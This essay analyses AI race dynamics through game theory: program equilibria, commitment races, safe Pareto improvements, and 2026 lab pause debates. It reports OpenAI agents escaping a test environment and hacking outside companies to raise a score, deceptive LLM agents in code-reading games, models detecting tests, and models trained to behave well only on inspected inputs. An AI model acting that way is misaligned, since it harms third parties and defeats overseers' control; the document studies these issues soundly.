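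The identical-text program is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment or uses a different programming language. An extra comment would therefore lower each lab's payoff by 30.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both try this, each simulation starts another and they never finish. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. Against this program, a lab that always goes Fast expects only 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 20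 = 22.5. With three players the simple version fails because each simulation starts almost two more (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about the other program's text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its rules of proof yield only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

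Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that when they asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95% guessed that both programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself.

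Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of C, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. Anyone can establish this much ("if C is provable, C is true") by reading the code.
2. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then C is true".
3. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable, and the two together give a proof of C. By step 1, C is true.
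4. Step 3 has established that if S is provable, C is true. That is exactly what S says, so S is now proved. By step 3, C is provable too, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

No matching argument leads two FairBots to defect, because a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate and defects only when its search fails. Two programs that follow the opposite rule, cooperating unless they find a proof that the other will defect, both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous. The reasoning is the same as for two FairBots, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

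Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets this generous program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one proof system with a computer-checked argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so one must cooperate and the other must defect. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects.

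FairBot also cooperates with a program that would cooperate with anyone. In the two-lab game, it would get 50 against such a program when it could have got 70 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
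|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical text** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Cooperate unless proof of defection** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. Trying every possible proof would take far too long, but a designer could supply the right proof in advance, so that each program would only have to check it.

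Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could do something similar. If two companies each have an internal rule to cooperate once they know the other will, they could open their records to each other and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Signing it would trigger both rules, which would make the prediction true. Company rules are less binding than code, though, since a board can reinterpret or change them after the inspection.

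### The rush to commit

A player can also use a program to commit in advance to extorting the other side. In the game of chicken, a program that always drives straight beats one that reads its code and swerves to avoid a crash. So a program that reads its opponent's code and chooses the best response is easy to exploit with a program that reads nothing.

This gives each side a reason to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents may commit as early as they can, before they have thought enough, with possibly disastrous results. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone else's malice caused its bad options, so it gives in to whoever has already committed.

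Suppose two AI agents are dividing 100, and each can lock in a demand for 60. An agent that sees the other's demand before locking in its own accepts 40. If neither locks in, they split the money evenly. If both lock in before seeing the other's demand, both get nothing. An agent that thinks the other has a 10% chance of locking in expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 from locking in and 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 49 from waiting, so it locks in. If both agents reason this way, they end up with nothing. Locking in has the higher expected payoff unless the other agent is at least 20% likely to lock in too.

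An agent that refuses to reward demands it considers unfair is protected from extortion, but it may still clash with an agent that has a different idea of fairness. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can resist pressure by making its own commitment before it simulates the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

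Threats can also backfire. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's AI agent gives in, the threat costs her nothing. If it refuses and she has bound herself to follow through, she loses $100 and his business suffers, leaving both worse off than if she had never made the threat.

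### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties can't easily prevent such clashes by agreeing on who should give way, because that is what they are fighting about. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose making the clash itself less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original, however the original would have gone, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

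In their example, two countries both want a desert that turns out to contain oil, and each may demand it with military force. Suppose each country sends a delegate who can demand the desert or concede it. If both demand it, there is a war. The two countries now agree to leave their armies at home and settle any clash in court. They also tell their delegates to treat a clash as though it still meant war. These payoffs are invented, with the first country's listed first:

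| What the delegates do | Original payoffs | Payoffs the delegates are told to assume | Actual payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both concede** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see the same game as before, so they should play it the same way. Neither country can then be worse off, because nothing changes if the delegates would have avoided a clash, and each country gets 0.5 instead of −5 if they would have clashed.

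The false payoffs are essential. If the delegates knew that a clash was worth 0.5, demanding would be dominant, and they would always end up in court. A country that would otherwise have got 2 would then be worse off. For the same reason, each country is tempted to tell its delegate the truth in secret, so the scheme works only if each country can check the other's instructions, which is much easier with a program than with a diplomat. The countries must also be confident that the delegates will play the new game as they would have played the old one.

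*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses "renegotiation" instead of false payoffs. Each program keeps its original demand but adds a rule for when the demands clash. If the other program has a compatible rule, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

One player can also do something similar alone by giving its agent a surrogate goal. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money and is just as likely to get what she wants, but if the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed. This only works if Alice believes that the agent really cares. She also gains nothing by switching threats, so Bob may want the agent to resist the advertising threat slightly more, to give her a reason to switch.

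Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models this goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Two methods worked much better than explaining the goal in a prompt. One was to train the model further on examples. The other was to have the model identify a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation in a fresh context. The translation method had the fewest side effects. In early trials, models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to give in to pointless ones. They did the training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The experiment didn't test whether an opponent would believe that a model had the goal.

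### Can neural networks use these methods?

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that anyone with the file can read, but nobody can use them to prove what the model will do in a negotiation, so FairBot's method can't yet be used on language models. The identical-text test is easier to apply, because comparing two files doesn't require understanding them. But two customers may give the same model opposite instructions, so the test would have to cover the instructions too. Simulation only requires running the other model, but like a safety test, it can fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

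A model can also write a short program that plays for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

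Accuracy of 88% may be enough to support cooperation. Suppose Lab B's program recognises Lab A's intentions 88% of the time and chooses whichever speed it expects A to choose. A Careful program then earns Lab A 0.88 × 50 − 0.12 × 15 = 42.2, while a Fast one earns it 0.12 × 70 + 0.88 × 20 = 26. But this assumes the mistakes are random. People wrote the strategies in the test for ordinary tournaments, whereas a lab that wanted to cheat would write code designed to be misread.

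Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play each other. The agents revised their programs over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much better than them. In a simulation where successful types spread, the prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told simply to maximise their score took over the population.

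The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. They came to rely instead on the history of play, as players do in any repeated game. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can write sensible strategies than that readable code made them cooperate.

Real AI systems will usually have partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs that receive a signal about which program they face. Transparency runs from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. When programs had to be 80% sure before cooperating that they faced one they would cooperate with, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency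 to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the kind of signal.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that partial information can be useless. If each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the two-lab example, both labs would be Fast again. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because a developer might train a model to behave well on every input inspectors are likely to try, but differently on an input they are unlikely to try. Even a perfect inspection of the weights wouldn't help if the developer could run a different model afterwards.

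## How well do the models match what companies and states have done?

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace of development while their companies went on releasing more capable models. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but other accounts could explain it too, and the record is a useful test only where they predict different things. A lab would behave like this under each:

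| Account | A promise to stop alone | If rivals verifiably slow down | A binding limit on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Drops it once it is costly | Keeps racing | Wants it |
| **Stag hunt** | Drops it if rivals race | Slows down too | Welcomes it, but mainly needs assurance |
| **No dilemma, because the risk is low** | Has no reason to make it | Keeps racing | Opposes it, unless it hurts rivals more |
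| **No dilemma, because the risk is overwhelming** | Keeps it | Slows down anyway | Hardly needs it |

In the two-lab example, raising L, the loss each lab would suffer in a disaster, changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt and eventually makes Careful the dominant strategy. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give much the same predictions about promises and binding limits. Their predictions differ clearly only on what a lab does once it can see that its rivals have slowed down.

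### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. The company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a "collective action problem" and says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. One executive told Time that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

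Both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt would predict this, but competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic's announcement (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security against model theft "currently not possible". Even a lab with no rivals would have had trouble with the tests and the security standard.

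Anthropic's older policy provides some evidence against a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab would do better by exploiting a careful rival than by copying it. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for rivals to do the same. However, Anthropic describes the burden of those safeguards as reasonable, and a lab gains little by skipping a precaution that is easy to take, so the copying is weak evidence that labs would match a slowdown.

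Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. It does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless.

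This is how a player should behave in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to match careful rivals wouldn't be credible, because a lab with careful rivals gains by going Fast. The condition is hard to meet because every competitor must provide strong evidence. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of doing so, all five will only 59% of the time. At 70% each, the figure is 17%. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the condition holds.

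The change made other promises less believable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now saw no value in any lab's safety promises. Such distrust does more harm in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in a stag hunt will hold back only if it expects others to.

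### An option to slow down

In June Anthropic began calling for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. It warned that AI might become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic expected that it would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. It said that a pause by one lab would change who was in front but achieve much less than a joint pause.

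The report's warning that a developer could take the lead by quietly continuing while others paused describes a prisoner's dilemma, while its expectation that Anthropic would stop if others did describes a stag hunt. Both can hold if labs deal with each other repeatedly and discover cheating quickly, because cheating then gains them little. But Anthropic concedes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

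On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a test. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause its own training. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

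A lab that stops without waiting for its rivals doesn't fit the simplest prisoner's dilemma. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since it had lost control of its agents, which had attacked other businesses. The pause was also short. In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces what a lab stands to gain by about 2.5%, so a two-week pause would reduce it by a little over 1%.

OpenAI had also pledged in its safety policy to stop development at a "critical" level of danger until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company hadn't confirmed whether the incident had done so. Anthropic had found with its own thresholds that a promise is hard to enforce if people can't agree on when it applies.

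A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsements don't show which game they think they are playing, because a lab in either game would want those tools. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a signatory, gave a reason that fits a stag hunt better. He hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone would know it and know that the others knew it. Common knowledge can't change a lab's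 choice if going Fast is best whatever its rival does, but in a stag hunt it could give each lab enough confidence in its rival to be Careful.

### September and after

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major advance. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days after that, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* places all these events within about a week. OpenAI's previous major release, GPT-5.6, was still new in July.

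The essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September went further than the July statement. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote. He set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
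3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. One company moved first and its main rival followed within hours, as a stag hunt would predict. However, both companies agreed only to let evaluators watch, and neither promised to slow down alone.

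In *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thinks this kind of monitoring is weak. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators could still influence a lab if its rivals responded to the evaluators' findings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can gain by revealing its progress because this makes it easier for its rival to hold back.

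Amodei's essay also gives a reason for his change of mind that has little to do with rivals. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, the benefit of waiting rose between 2023 and 2026 even if competition didn't change.

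In Beijing's first response, China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's slowdown plan, which also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The models of Roussel and colleagues would lead us to expect this, since a state that is behind has the least reason to accept a pause that keeps it behind. But we don't know from this how China would respond to an offer without the chip controls.

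On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed. By early December Amodei had written a second essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists proposals that include a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit was thus still a proposal for legislation nearly three months after the first essay.

The record therefore fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt about equally well. Telling them apart would require seeing how a lab behaves when its rivals have verifiably slowed down, and the signatories of the July statement said that the tools for such a slowdown didn't exist. Commentators have mostly called it a prisoner's dilemma anyway. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" because neither will slow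 down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, the game is a stag hunt.

### "They could just stop"

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes two objections to the July statement, and they rest on opposite assumptions. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.

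Sinofsky's remark implies that people who really feared a disaster would stop whatever their rivals did. In the two-lab example, that is true only if L is above 800. With L = 400, a lab facing a Fast rival expects −60 if it is Careful and −40 if it is Fast. So it races, even though it thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as winning is good. A company's failure to stop therefore doesn't show that its warnings are insincere.

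A better version of the objection is that companies can do many useful things without dropping out of the race, such as moving more staff to safety work or supporting laws that require audits. Mowshowitz argues that the labs all invest far too little in safety even for their own good. If he is right, competition doesn't excuse this underinvestment, since a lab would do better to spend more whatever its rivals did.

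### "Why would China wait?"

Catalini's question assumes that China would race whatever the US did. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same assumption in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, racing is the best response for the US in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. But an agreement depends on what the US would do if China were willing to stop, and that statement doesn't settle this. Bessent also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Someone who values winning that highly is more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

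The administration Bessent serves in had already slowed American companies that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These were short delays to releases rather than a pause in research, but they show that the US will accept some delay for the sake of safety without a matching promise from China.

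One possible answer to Catalini's question is that China might wait if its leaders feared losing control of AI and could check that the US was waiting too. The offer in Amodei's essay gave them little reason to believe the US would wait, because it came with a request to cut off China's supply of chips.

### Money, low risk and talk that costs nothing

Companies may also race because waiting would cost them sales. In the two-lab example, a lab without a rival gets 100 if it is Careful and 70 if it is Fast. If being Careful also lost it more than 30 in revenue, it would go Fast even without a rival. Two labs in that position wouldn't want a joint slowdown either. Each gets 50 if both are Careful, so losing more than 30 in revenue would leave it with less than the 20 it gets if both race. A company under that much commercial pressure could call for a joint slowdown only if it didn't mean it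 or expected to gain in some other way.

Anthropic might have expected to gain from a slowdown, since a limit on speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. This motive doesn't explain why Altman agreed, though, because Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

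Some people think the risk is low. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the idea that recursive self-improvement will lead to an all-powerful AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If Meta's leaders think the risk is low, a race looks harmless to them, and cautious labs can't count on Meta to hold back.

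It is harder to believe that everyone at Anthropic thinks the risk is low. One of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, left in September because he didn't want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Resigning is better evidence of a researcher's beliefs than signing a statement, because he gives up much more, but employees' fears aren't evidence of what the company will do.

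Many of the year's statements required little sacrifice from those who made them. Anthropic's June report came three days after the company filed to go public, as the Miami Herald noted. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that Anthropic wanted people to talk about an option it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what they support in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

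We can estimate how much a statement should change our minds. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a company wants a joint slowdown. If it does, it is 90% likely to endorse a statement like the one in July, and if it doesn't, it is 60% likely to endorse it for the publicity. Its endorsement then raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If it instead took an expensive action that 30% of sincere companies and 3% of insincere ones would choose, the chance would rise from 50% to 91%.

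In September, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, a step that could be expensive. But companies also delay share sales because they expect a poor price. If 15% of insincere companies would delay for reasons like this, the chance that OpenAI is sincere rises only to 67%. Delaying a share sale also doesn't directly slow research. Better evidence of sincerity would be a company holding back a finished model while a rival released one, or supporting a law that would cost it more than its competitors.

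### Can the method be trusted?

The method has problems that a longer record wouldn't fix. Nobody has measured the payoffs or the probability of disaster. According to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, gives a formula for when mutual restraint is stable. At a 2% risk, it is stable only if a disaster is more than 49 times as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to four times at a 20% risk and 0.11 times at 90%. People who accept the same model can therefore disagree about which game they are in.

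People within the same company or state also disagree with one another. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement the same day Zuckerberg attacked the rival labs. According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by then, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

A divided group may not even have a consistent ranking of outcomes. Suppose three directors are choosing between racing, pacing and stopping:

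| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Race | Pace | Stop |
| **Director B** | Pace | Stop | Race |
| **Director C** | Stop | Race | Pace |

One majority of the company's board prefers racing to pacing, another prefers pacing to stopping, and a third prefers stopping to racing. No set of payoffs can describe these circular preferences. The board's decision depends on the order in which it votes on the options, so an outsider might influence the company more by changing that order than by changing the company's incentives.

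Another weakness is that many games have more than one equilibrium, so a model can fit opposite outcomes without predicting either. For example, a modeller who treats the labs as players in a stag hunt can say that they reached the good equilibrium if they agree to slow down in 2027, or that they are stuck in the bad one if they don't.

Modellers can also choose assumptions that give the answer they want. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum changed one payoff from 4 to 3, racing was no longer strictly dominant. Polborn's two papers reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether extra rivals add risk. This can happen without dishonesty, because several assumptions are often reasonable and the evidence isn't good enough to choose between them.

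Defenders of game theory can reply that critics can at least find a model's assumptions. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues rules out a game of chicken by assuming that a second accelerating country adds no risk, and anyone can see that assumption, change it and redo the calculation. Assumptions are easier to miss in prose arguments. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what Amodei means by a lead in AI, including which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. Amodei would have had to answer those questions before he could fill in a payoff table.

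Models also help people decide what to find out. Few people would think to ask how much danger a second reckless lab adds, but in the two-lab example this can determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. For an agreement with China, how quickly each side would notice cheating matters more than which side is currently ahead.

The defenders' best reply is that a model can refute a bad argument without measured payoffs, because one consistent counterexample is enough. The two-lab example uses invented numbers but still refutes Sinofsky's argument, and Tan's model refutes the claim that a worse catastrophe must make rivals more careful. Using a model to forecast what the labs will do next year is much riskier, because the forecast depends on the numbers being right.

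### Does talk of a race start one?

People who call AI development a race may make it more like one. Suppose L is 300 in the two-lab example, so the labs are in a stag hunt. Each lab expects 50 if both are Careful, but only 40 if it goes Fast alone. Now suppose that talk of a decisive victory persuades both labs that the prize is worth 200 instead of 100. Each lab then expects 100 if both are Careful, but 0.85 × 200 − 0.15 × 300 = 125 if it goes Fast alone, so the change in belief is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

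Describing AI development as a race doesn't always push people to go faster. Bessent talks of China pulling ahead as a reason not to pause, while Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" as a reason to slow down together. It matters more whether the speaker says that someone can win safely and that the rival will never stop.

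Past rivalries provide some evidence that false beliefs about a rival can drive a race. Exaggerated fears of the Soviet Union drove the American missile build-up of the 1950s, and exaggerated fears of Germany helped start work on the atomic bomb. But these cases can't show that talk of a race led the governments to act as they did, since they also had intelligence reports and real enemies.

The US atomic bomb project also outlasted the rivalry with Germany that started it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the US tested its first bomb in July. The war with Japan gave the US another reason to continue, and by then it had spent years and vast resources on the work. AI companies have investors and customers to satisfy as well as rivals to beat, so even proof that China had slowed down might not lead them to do the same.
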